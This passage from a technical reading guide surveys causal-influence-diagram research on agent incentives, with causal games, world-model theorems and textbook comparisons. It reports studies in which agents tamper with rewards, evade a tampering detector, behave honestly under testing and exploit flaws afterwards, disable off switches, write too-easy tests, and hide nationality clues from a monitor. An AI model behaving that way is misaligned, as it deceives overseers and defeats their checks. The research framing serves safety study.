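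The agent may be able to change how it represents its beliefs, which again leads to time-inconsistency. Suppose (0.9, 0.1) means that the agent is 90% sure it has succeeded. If it started writing that same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore have a reason to preserve the model it uses for prediction. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the model, as long as it is private and the reward function stays fixed.

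Most of these remedies are older than the causal analysis. Everitt, Carey and colleagues observe in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that people developed them independently of it, yet they all work by cutting causal links. Some evaluate the future using the present version of a variable, which causes time-inconsistency and gives the agent no incentive to learn. Others use a hidden variable that the agent can't influence and has to infer.

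### How much causal theory the nine claims need

Five of the nine claims need nothing beyond directed paths.

| Claim | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| 1. A standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function | Directed paths |
| 2. A TI-considering agent can only have a reason to preserve it | Directed paths and d-separation |
| 3. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it | Directed paths |
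| 4. A direct learning agent can only have a reason to make the user's data more informative | Directed paths and d-separation |
| 5. An agent with a counterfactual reward function can only have a reason to make the actual one more informative | Counterfactuals, directed paths and d-separation |
| 6. A standard agent may have a reason to tamper with the reward function's input | Directed paths |
| 7. Some history-based reward function avoids the problem of false input | No causal theory |
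| 8. A TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have a reason to preserve its predictive model | Directed paths |
| 9. A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no reason to influence that model | Directed paths |

Claims 1, 6 and 8 are worded with "may" because a path shows only that influence is possible. The gridworlds contain actual cases of claims 1 and 6. For claims 2 and 8, a reader must also accept a diagram with several decision-makers, but does not need the game theory that usually goes with such a diagram.

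### Do trained agents pursue reward?

All nine claims concern agents that choose actions to maximise some form of reward. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent this way and leave aside whether training produces one. The best-known objection is in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward to the pizza.

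The essay is about policy gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The network itself doesn't have to represent reward or plan to get it. Training can't reinforce stepping on the special tiles if the agent never does it, so the agent may keep collecting diamonds even if tampering would bring more reward.

One reply is that other agents do plan for reward. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The appendix to the reward tampering paper describes a standard agent that predicts the total reward of every possible policy and picks the best, so the objection does not apply to that agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward was the target for a broad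 range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

Another reply is that a network can learn to tamper without having reward as its goal. If it tampers by chance during training and gets more reward, training makes tampering more likely. On this view, the diagrams describe what training encourages, which helps the people designing it, but they don't reliably predict what a particular network will do in a new situation.

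Even for a known algorithm, it can be hard to tell what it maximises. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the chosen action with another. They compared four algorithms:

- Q-learning estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. It updates an estimate by assuming that the best available action will come next, even if the supervisor would override it.
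- Virtual Sarsa assumes instead that the agent's own choice of next action will go ahead.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really came next, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of a whole policy and favour those that bring more reward.

In one experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. It could complete either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3, respectively. If the agent chose the real task, the supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3.

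| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Rarely gets there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well during testing and exploit the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the safest here, because they let the supervisor see that the reward is flawed. In another gridworld, these two algorithms also left an off switch alone, while the other two disabled it.

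Ignoring overrides has a drawback, however. In a gridworld where drinking whisky earned a small reward but made later actions erratic, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it and the other algorithms did not. The reward tampering paper suggests that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, and here it failed to account for the whisky's effect on its later actions.

### Experiments on tampering

Early experiments on reward tampering by neural network agents used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (*REALab*, 2020) built it because ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't interfere with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks encodes the reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks.

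Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents there to collect apples. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
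| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradients with approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The detector recognised tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to evade it. The approval agents instead received a score for how good an action was in the long run, and considered only the current step's score. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but receives a score for another, which it draws independently from the same policy.

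Suppose collecting an apple deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 100 to whatever score the agent receives next. Without decoupling, tampering scores 100 and collecting scores 1. With decoupling, if the agent tampers on a tenth of its steps, the false bonus adds an average of 10 to the score for either action. Collecting then averages 11 and tampering averages 10, so training favours collecting.

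The proof requires tampering to raise all scores equally, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The approval scores in the experiment also came from a network trained on the true reward, which real designers would not have. The standard agent's 78% is still good evidence that training can produce tampering, but it doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing reward or had merely picked up a habit of moving blocks.

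More recent evidence comes from *MONA*, in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a program and then the program itself. The model's score depended partly on these tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. In a second task, the model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them from the summaries. It learned to hide clues to nationality in the summaries, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

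Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA, a method that trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards. They informally explain a control incentive as the agent being able to do better by controlling a variable directly. That describes the value of control, but the theorem concerns instrumental control incentives, so a reader who knows the difference should follow the proof and the diagram.

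In the programming task, MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs. In the loan task, nationality no longer affected the decisions. In a gridworld task, an agent could double its reward by blocking a camera before pushing boxes into a hole. Ordinary agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

The proof assumes that the overseer's judgement doesn't depend on the action's actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. This restored a path from the summary through the later decision to the reward, and the model went back to encoding nationality.

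The programming experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve. MONA also can't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its program. It removes only the incentive that comes from training on later rewards, so a model that had picked up the habit of tampering elsewhere could still tamper.

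## Research on agents that needs more than an introductory textbook

Every analysis so far has started from a diagram in which the modeller had already marked the decisions and utilities, usually for a single agent. Researchers also study how to test whether a system contains an agent, what changes when there are several agents, when an agent intends an outcome, and what an agent must have learned about its world to do well. All of this work uses the causal models already described, but a reader also needs some causal discovery, game theory, philosophy or probability theory, depending on the question.

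### Testing whether a system contains an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

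"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If somebody starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

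An ordinary influence diagram of this example has arrows from the mouse's decision to its position and from its position to its utility. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which is the rule that determines the variable from its parents. The three mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. Arrows run from the other two mechanisms to the policy, because the mouse would change its policy if either of them changed.

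The extra nodes distinguish interventions that an agent can adapt to from those it cannot. An intervention on a mechanism node happens before the agent settles on a policy, and an intervention on an ordinary node happens afterwards. In the mouse example, an experimenter could intervene on a mechanism node by moving the cheese in every trial, so that the mouse learns about the change, or on an ordinary node by moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

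#### How the test works

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph from data. Kenton and colleagues use a simple experimental method. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, they hold all the other variables fixed by intervention, change the first and see whether the second changes.

This shows that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese's location, but not which of them concerns the mouse's goal. To find out, the experimenters cut some of the links. If they stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no later link to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location. This identifies the cheese as the utility. Finally, the experimenters remove all the effects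 of the mouse's decision. If the variable really is a decision, its policy should stop responding, because the mouse gains nothing by adapting.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always respond optimally to the interventions and that the experimenters can replace any mechanism with any function. Another is that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot do share one, the procedure finds the decisions correctly but assigns them all to one agent. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the real utility, the procedure will label the variables that directly affect it as utilities instead.

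Oddly, under this definition a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but it is one together with its design process. The thermostat would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as part of an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer adapts. The definition is therefore not much help in deciding whether a particular trained network has goals.

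#### Independent mechanisms

Much of *Elements of Causal Inference* relies on the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and that knowing one provides no information about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. The principle helps researchers work out the direction of a causal arrow from data.

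Agents break this principle because their policies depend on the mechanisms that determine what their actions achieve. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against relying on it for data that agents helped produce, such as sociological data or the records of a reinforcement learning system during training.

The principle also matters for the graphical criteria in *Agent Incentives*. Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks can restore its incentive to change opinions if the prediction model is learned from past users' clicks. The mechanised graph shows this, unlike the ordinary diagram, as a path from the mechanism for opinions, through the mechanism for the reward, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the criteria are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. This assumption is often reasonable for a reward written by hand, but doubtful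 for one learned from data about the people the system influences.

Paul Christiano raised a related objection in 2019 about actor-critic designs. A diagram that seems reasonable treats only the critic as an agent, whose goal is to predict the reward accurately. By the criterion, the critic then has no incentive to influence the environment, although the system as a whole clearly tries to. Kenton and colleagues reply that their procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, so a single-agent criterion does not apply. If the modeller merges the two into one decision, the expected incentive appears. This explains the mistake, but researchers would still need a definition of incentives that works for several agents at once.

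### Causal games

A causal game is a causal influence diagram in which each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a gardener sometimes sows new grass. Birds like to eat the seed, but from a distance they can see only whether the sprinkler is on. The gardener wants to water new grass without attracting the birds.

In the diagram, information links run from the seed to the gardener's decision and from the sprinkler to the birds' decision, but none runs from the seed to the birds' decision. The only directed path from the sprinkler to the birds' food passes through the birds' decision, so the sprinkler matters to them only for the information it gives them.

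Some invented numbers show how the agents' policies depend on each other. Suppose there is new seed on 30% of days.

| Event | Gardener's utility | Birds' utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener waters new grass | +5 | 0 |
| Gardener waters established grass | −2 | 0 |
| Birds visit when there is seed | −8 | +1 |
| Birds visit when there is no seed | 0 | −1 |

If the gardener watered only new grass, the birds would know that a running sprinkler meant seed, and they would come. The gardener would then get 5 − 8 = −3 on those days, and would do better to leave the sprinkler off and get 0. But if the sprinkler is always off, the birds can't tell when there is seed, and a visit is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to them on average, so they stay away and the new grass goes without water.

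This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. With several agents, equilibria replace the optimal policies of the earlier analyses, and this makes causal questions harder to answer. Suppose somebody switches the sprinkler on by hand after the agents have settled on their policies. The birds could then come with any probability from 5/8 to 1, depending on the equilibrium. The sprinkler never runs in equilibrium, so the birds lose nothing whatever they plan to do when it does, and the gardener is deterred as long as they would come with a probability of at least 5/8, because 5 − 8 × 5/8 = 0. However, if the birds knew in advance that the sprinkler would run every day, they could learn nothing about the seed from it and would stay away.

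Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, ask what is true in every equilibrium, for example whether an intervention would always raise a certain agent's expected utility. They build on Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, whose arrows did not have to be causal. They make the arrows causal and add functions, which lets them answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

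Causal games also add mechanism nodes, including nodes for the agents' policies. The gardener's best policy depends on the birds' policy, and the birds' best policy depends on the gardener's, so arrows run in both directions between the two. Introductory textbooks usually exclude such cycles because equations with cycles may have several solutions or none. In a causal game, the different solutions correspond to different equilibria. An analyst can use a graphical criterion, similar to the test for soluble diagrams, to find out which mechanisms matter to an agent's best policy.

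Economists often represent such a game as an extensive-form game, a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of moves. The causal game shows directly that the birds care about the sprinkler only as a clue, whereas in a tree one could discover this by comparing the payoffs at the ends of the branches. A causal game can also reveal more subgames than the tree does. Subgames are parts of a game that one can solve separately, and finding more of them helps rule out equilibria that depend on threats an agent would never carry out.

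Unlike the reward tampering paper, this work requires knowledge of the game theory concepts of best responses, Nash equilibria and subgames.

### Intention, deception and harm

Definitions of intention, deception and harm all compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which has produced much of the research on agent incentives, lists papers on all three. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues formalise intention and connect it to behaviour that researchers can test in language models. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues define deception and give graphical criteria for it. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson argue that an agent needs causal understanding to keep harm low when its environment changes.

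#### Reasons and side effects

The gardener had an instrumental control incentive on both the green grass and the water bill. A simple test for intention, which distinguishes the two, is whether the agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed.

On a dry day, the gardener gets 8 by running the sprinkler and 0 by leaving it off. If the grass were certain to be green anyway, leaving the sprinkler off would bring 10, so the gardener would stop watering. The green grass is therefore a reason for running the sprinkler. If the water bill were certain to arrive anyway, running the sprinkler would still bring 8 and leaving it off would bring −2. The gardener would keep watering, so the bill is only a side effect.

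The test needs some refinement for agents with more than one reason to act. Suppose the gardener also enjoys the cool air from the sprinkler, enough to run it for that alone. Guaranteeing green grass would then not change the gardener's decision, and the test would give the wrong result, that the gardener did not intend the grass to be green. A better definition allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together.

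On a common definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. In the game with the birds, the gardener leaves the sprinkler off on a day when there is new seed. If the birds were certain to stay away, the gardener would water the grass and gain 5, so keeping them away is the reason for leaving the sprinkler off. The birds act as though there were no seed, which is false on that day, yet their estimate of 0.3 is correct on average. Whether this is deception depends on when an agent counts as believing something, which the causal model alone does not determine.

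#### Harm and actual causation

Identifying harm requires counterfactuals, even when there is plenty of experimental data. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. A randomised trial would give the same results in both cases, just as the experiment with political posts could not show which users would have clicked on something else. If harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the drug harms nobody in the first case and half of those who take it in the second.

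The definition of harm also needs a standard of comparison. A doctor who prescribes a weak drug when a stronger one is available leaves the patient better off than with no treatment, but worse off than with the stronger drug. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the doctor should have done by default. Designers of a path-specific objective similarly have to choose a default action.

A further difficulty is deciding what caused a particular event, which philosophers call the problem of actual causation. Suppose a gardener who waters every day runs the sprinkler in the rain. The grass would have been green with only the sprinkler or only the rain, so neither passes a simple counterfactual test for being a cause. One remedy is to test the sprinkler again while supposing that there was no rain. The sprinkler then makes a difference, so it counts as a cause. But a definition of this kind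 has to restrict which suppositions are allowed, or too many things will qualify as causes. Someone who can compute counterfactuals can do the arithmetic in these definitions, but needs the philosophical literature to judge whether the definitions are right.

Critics have also doubted whether anyone can obtain the causal models these definitions require. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, and that researchers can recover it from the agent's behaviour.

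### What capable agents must have learned

This reply relies on a theorem about world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term can refer to models that predict what happens next, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and Everitt use it to mean a causal model, which predicts the effects of interventions on any of its variables. A later theorem concerns a predictive model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

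#### Recovering a causal model from decisions

The 2024 theorem considers an agent with one decision and a known utility function. The agent has to perform well, without retraining, after a wide range of changes to its environment. Each change is an intervention that sets a variable to a constant or relabels its values, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

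If the agent's policy is optimal after every such change, its decisions are almost always enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. For example, suppose a walker who cannot see whether it is cloudy must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Going without it is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, and carrying it is worth 6 either way. The walker should therefore carry it if the probability of rain is above 0.4.

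Suppose we don't know how clouds and rain are related, but we can tell the walker about interventions on the weather and see what they do with the umbrella.

1. We say that somebody has made the sky cloudy with probability q, and has otherwise prevented rain. As we raise q, the walker starts to carry the umbrella at q = 0.5. At that point the probability of rain must be 0.4, so 0.5 × P(rain | do(cloudy)) = 0.4. This gives P(rain | do(cloudy)) = 0.8.
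2. We say that somebody has cleared the sky with probability q, and has otherwise made it rain. This time the walker stops carrying the umbrella at q = 2/3. So 2/3 × P(rain | do(clear)) + 1/3 = 0.4, which gives P(rain | do(clear)) = 0.1.

Changing the sky from clear to cloudy raises the probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8, so clouds affect rain. If rain affected clouds instead, the probability of rain would have been the same under both skies. The walker's decisions show the direction of the arrow, which a weather record could not have shown. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same method for larger graphs.

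The word "almost" excludes special cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove a version of the result for imperfect agents. An agent's regret is the difference between its expected utility and the best attainable. If the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to it, though weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions there, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

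#### Recovering a predictive model from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

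In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals and sees which it pursues. Suppose the garden pump starts with probability 0.7 each time the agent presses the switch. The agent must press it ten times and choose whether to aim for at most r starts or more than r starts. The pump starts more than six times with probability 0.65, but more than seven times with probability only 0.38. A good agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is 6 and for "at most r" when r is 7. An observer who sees the agent change goals when r reaches 7 out of 10 can infer that the pump starts about 70% of the time.

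Longer sequences give more precise estimates. Let P be the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, n the greatest depth of the agent's goals and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the pump, with n = 101, this is about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that achieves its goals half as often as it could. An agent that can pursue long sequences of steps must therefore have learned an accurate model even if it often fails.

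The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the exact probabilities. It can choose the action most likely to start the pump without knowing how often that action works.

#### Causal and predictive models

| | 2024 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
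| What the agent does well | One task, after many changes to its environment | Many goals in one environment |
| What its behaviour reveals | The causal graph and probabilities of the variables that affect its utility | The probability of each next state after each action |
| Extra background | Bayesian networks, mixtures of interventions and decision theory | Markov decision processes, binomial probabilities and some temporal logic |

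A predictive model contains some causal information, because it gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but it can leave other causal questions unanswered. Suppose each state records both the clouds and the rain. A model that predicts the next state is enough for planning, but it may be consistent with both a graph in which clouds affect rain and one in which rain affects clouds. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. A reader needs very little of Pearl's theory to follow the 2025 proof, but has to know the difference between observing and intervening to see what the result leaves out.

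#### How far the theorems reach

The most obvious objection is that no real agent performs well under every intervention or on every goal. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. There is some experimental evidence for the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. However, an environment this small is very far from the real world.

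It is also unclear what it means for an agent to "contain" a model. The theorems show that an observer could work out the model from the policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the agent represents the model internally or uses it to plan. The results are therefore weaker than the papers' titles suggest, but they are not trivial. In the walker example, a single decision about an umbrella revealed how two hidden variables affect each other.

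The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require a model, because an agent can simply react to the world. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this view. It is a good answer for agents that pursue long sequences of goals, but their result about immediate outcomes is consistent with Brooks's view of simpler agents.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that cannot see the whole state, which the 2025 theorem excluded. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) is about similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead starts with a causal model and uses it to plan when the agent doesn't know which change has occurred.

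#### Asking an agent what it knows

If capable agents have learned so much about the world, it would be useful to ask them about it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to examine whether developers can train a system to answer honestly, that is, to report what it believes. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports and can check its answers about these measurements, but they cannot reward correct answers about sunshine because they have no record of it.

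Training may produce an honest system, which reports its beliefs, or one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be correct. As long as the evaluators are right, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. Suppose the evaluators rely on a wind gauge that later jams at zero, and they don't notice. An honest system that knows about the fault might answer that it is windy, while the other would answer that there is no wind. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

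The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. It also does not directly rule out recovering a model from an agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues do, because their method does not involve asking the agent to describe the world. But their method depends on the agent competently pursuing the goals it is given. If the agent pursued some other goal instead, the recovered model could be wrong.

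## What each textbook covers and leaves out

The Causal Incentives Working Group recommends reading three books on causality in order, all written or co-written by Judea Pearl. The first is *The Book of Why*, a popular account by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. The second is the Primer, recommended for its introduction to the formal theory and its many exercises. The third is *Causality*, Pearl's main technical work, which the group calls the deepest and most detailed of the three but not an easy read. The group considers chapters 1, 3 and 7 the most important.

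These books cover the causal part of causal influence diagrams thoroughly. They help much less with decisions and utilities, which readers have to learn from books on decision problems or from the incentive papers.

### Starting with The Book of Why

*The Book of Why* has about 370 pages of text and is written for the general public. Four of its ten chapters, 162 pages in total, are directly useful for incentive analysis. Chapter 1 introduces the three kinds of causal question; chapter 3 covers chains, forks and colliders; chapter 8 covers counterfactuals; and chapter 9 covers mediation, the study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables. Most of the rest is about the history of statistics, the dispute over smoking and lung cancer, and methods for estimating effects.

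In a review of *The Book of Why*, Chaiken (2025) found its case for graphs convincing. She thought that drawing a hypothesis as a graph made its assumptions visible and gave analysts a shorthand for comparing models, and she likened Pearl's graphs to Richard Feynman's diagrams in physics. Incentive researchers use graphs for much the same reason. But the book has no exercises, and reading about counterfactuals does little to prepare someone to compute one. A reader who can already work out a simple counterfactual, such as whether yesterday's grass would have been green without the sprinkler, can start with the Primer.

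### The Primer and Elements compared

The Primer assumes very little mathematics. Pearl and colleagues spend 17 pages on probability and statistics, starting with what a variable is, and tell readers who know the basics to skip ahead to structural causal models. *Elements* starts at a higher level. Its first chapter defines a probability space on the first page and, three pages later, mentions the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. This material is harder than anything in *Agent Incentives*, but readers can avoid it, because Peters and colleagues suggest chapters 3 and 6 as alternative starting points.

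MIT Press offers the PDF of *Elements* for free under a Creative Commons licence, while the Primer is a commercial book from Wiley. Peters and colleagues keep a public list of known mistakes in *Elements*. In 2018, *Elements* won the American Statistical Association's award for education in causality.

The Primer has exercises at the end of most sections, and *Elements* has them at the end of chapters 3 to 10. Wiley gives the Primer's solutions to instructors, which is inconvenient for people studying alone. Some of the Primer's questions are good practice for reasoning about the value of information. In one of them, Z₁ and Z₂ both affect Z₃, Z₁ and Z₃ both affect X, and X affects W. Pearl and colleagues ask whether also measuring W would improve a prediction of Z₂ from Z₃. It can, because Z₃ is a collider, so knowing Z₃ opens the path Z₂ → Z₃ ← Z₁ → X → W, just as seeing the coded weather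 message made the key useful to the gardener. The exercise does not cover whether the better prediction would change anyone's decision.

The two books differ greatly in emphasis. In *Elements*, Peters and colleagues admit a bias towards telling cause from effect when there are only two variables, which they describe as perhaps both the most fundamental problem in causality and the least realistic. Their two main chapters on learning a graph from data take up 50 pages, while the Primer has about four on the subject. The Primer gives more space to counterfactuals, with a 38-page chapter compared with two sections totalling about five pages in *Elements*.

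The table shows where each book teaches the concepts the incentive papers use. "None" means the book has no section on the concept, though it may mention it in passing.

| Concept | *The Book of Why* (chapters) | Primer (sections) | *Elements* (sections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-separation | 3, informally | 2.2–2.4 | 6.1, 6.5 |
| Interventions | 1, 7 | 3.1 | 3.2, 6.3 |
| Soft interventions | None | 3.5, in part | 6.3, in part |
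| Counterfactuals | 1, 8 | 4.1–4.4 | 3.3, 6.4 |
| Mediation | 9 | 3.7, 4.4.5, 4.5.2 | None |
| Twin networks | None | None | None |
| Causal discovery | None | 2.5 | Chapters 4 and 7, 10.3 |
| Decision and utility nodes | None | None | None |
| Value of information | None | None | None |
| Games | None | None | None |

*Elements* has no section on mediation, which is the main reason not to rely on it alone. Instrumental control incentives and path-specific objectives both use nested counterfactuals, which textbooks normally introduce under mediation. *Elements* is still the better preparation for *Discovering Agents*, because it covers causal discovery in depth and explains the principle of independent mechanisms, which agents violate.

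*Elements* also has eight pages on episodic reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many separate rounds of the same task, such as hands of blackjack. They cover the problem of estimating how well a new strategy would do, given only records of rounds played with an old one. They don't deal with what the strategy would give the agent reason to control.

Readers need twin networks mainly to understand the counterfactual reward function in the reward tampering paper. The Primer nearly covers them in section 4.3.2, which represents a counterfactual outcome as a node in a modified copy of the graph. A reader who understands that section only has to learn how to join the copy to the original graph.

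### How close the Primer comes to a decision

The Primer has no decision nodes, but section 3.5 describes something very similar. Every earlier intervention in the book sets a variable to a constant. Here Pearl and colleagues consider a doctor who gives a drug only to patients whose temperature is above a certain level. They write this as do(X = g(Z)), where Z is the temperature and g is the doctor's rule. They also allow rules that choose X at random with probabilities that depend on Z. In an influence diagram, g would be a policy and Z would be an observation.

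To predict the result, one works out the effect of the prescribed action for each value of Z and then averages over the values:

P(Y = y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(Y = y | do(X = g(z)), Z = z) P(Z = z)

Suppose the gardener cannot see the rain and runs the sprinkler when a barometer, which is right on 95% of days, reads "dry". This happens on 68% of days, and the sprinkler then makes the grass certain to be green. On the other 32%, the sprinkler stays off and the grass is green with probability 0.89. The formula gives 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.89 ≈ 0.965. With the usual benefit of 10 and cost of 2, the expected utility is 10 × 0.965 − 2 × 0.68 = 8.29, as before.

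The Primer's formula evaluates only a rule that somebody has already chosen. To work with an influence diagram, a reader has to add three things, none of them difficult: a utility, a search for the rule that maximises it, and a comparison between the best rules with and without an observation.

The same section is useful for understanding the value of control, which involves soft interventions. But a soft intervention in *Agent Incentives* can use only the inputs the variable already had, whereas the doctor's rule can make treatment depend on a temperature that didn't influence it before.

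Pearl and colleagues do cite Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who introduced influence diagrams, but for a different idea. This is the rule that the joint probability of all the variables in a causal graph is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the first garden with a gardener, the product would be

P(rain) × π(sprinkler | rain) × P(grass | rain, sprinkler)

An intervention on the sprinkler deletes the middle factor, and a change of policy replaces it. Readers who understand this rule (section 1.5.2) will find it fairly easy to move from causal graphs to influence diagrams.

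### Which pages of the Primer to read

The Primer's four chapters run to 126 pages, and fewer than half of them bear on the four basic incentive concepts.

| Subject | Sections | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs and structural causal models | 1.4–1.5 | 24–33 | 10 |
| Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation | 2.1–2.4 | 35–48 | 14 |
| Interventions | 3.1 | 53–55 | 3 |
| Rules that depend on an observation | 3.5 | 70–72 | 3 |
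| Direct effects | 3.7 | 75–78 | 4 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.1–4.3.2 | 89–103 | 15 |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | 4.5.2 | 120–126 | 7 |
| **Total** | | | **56** |

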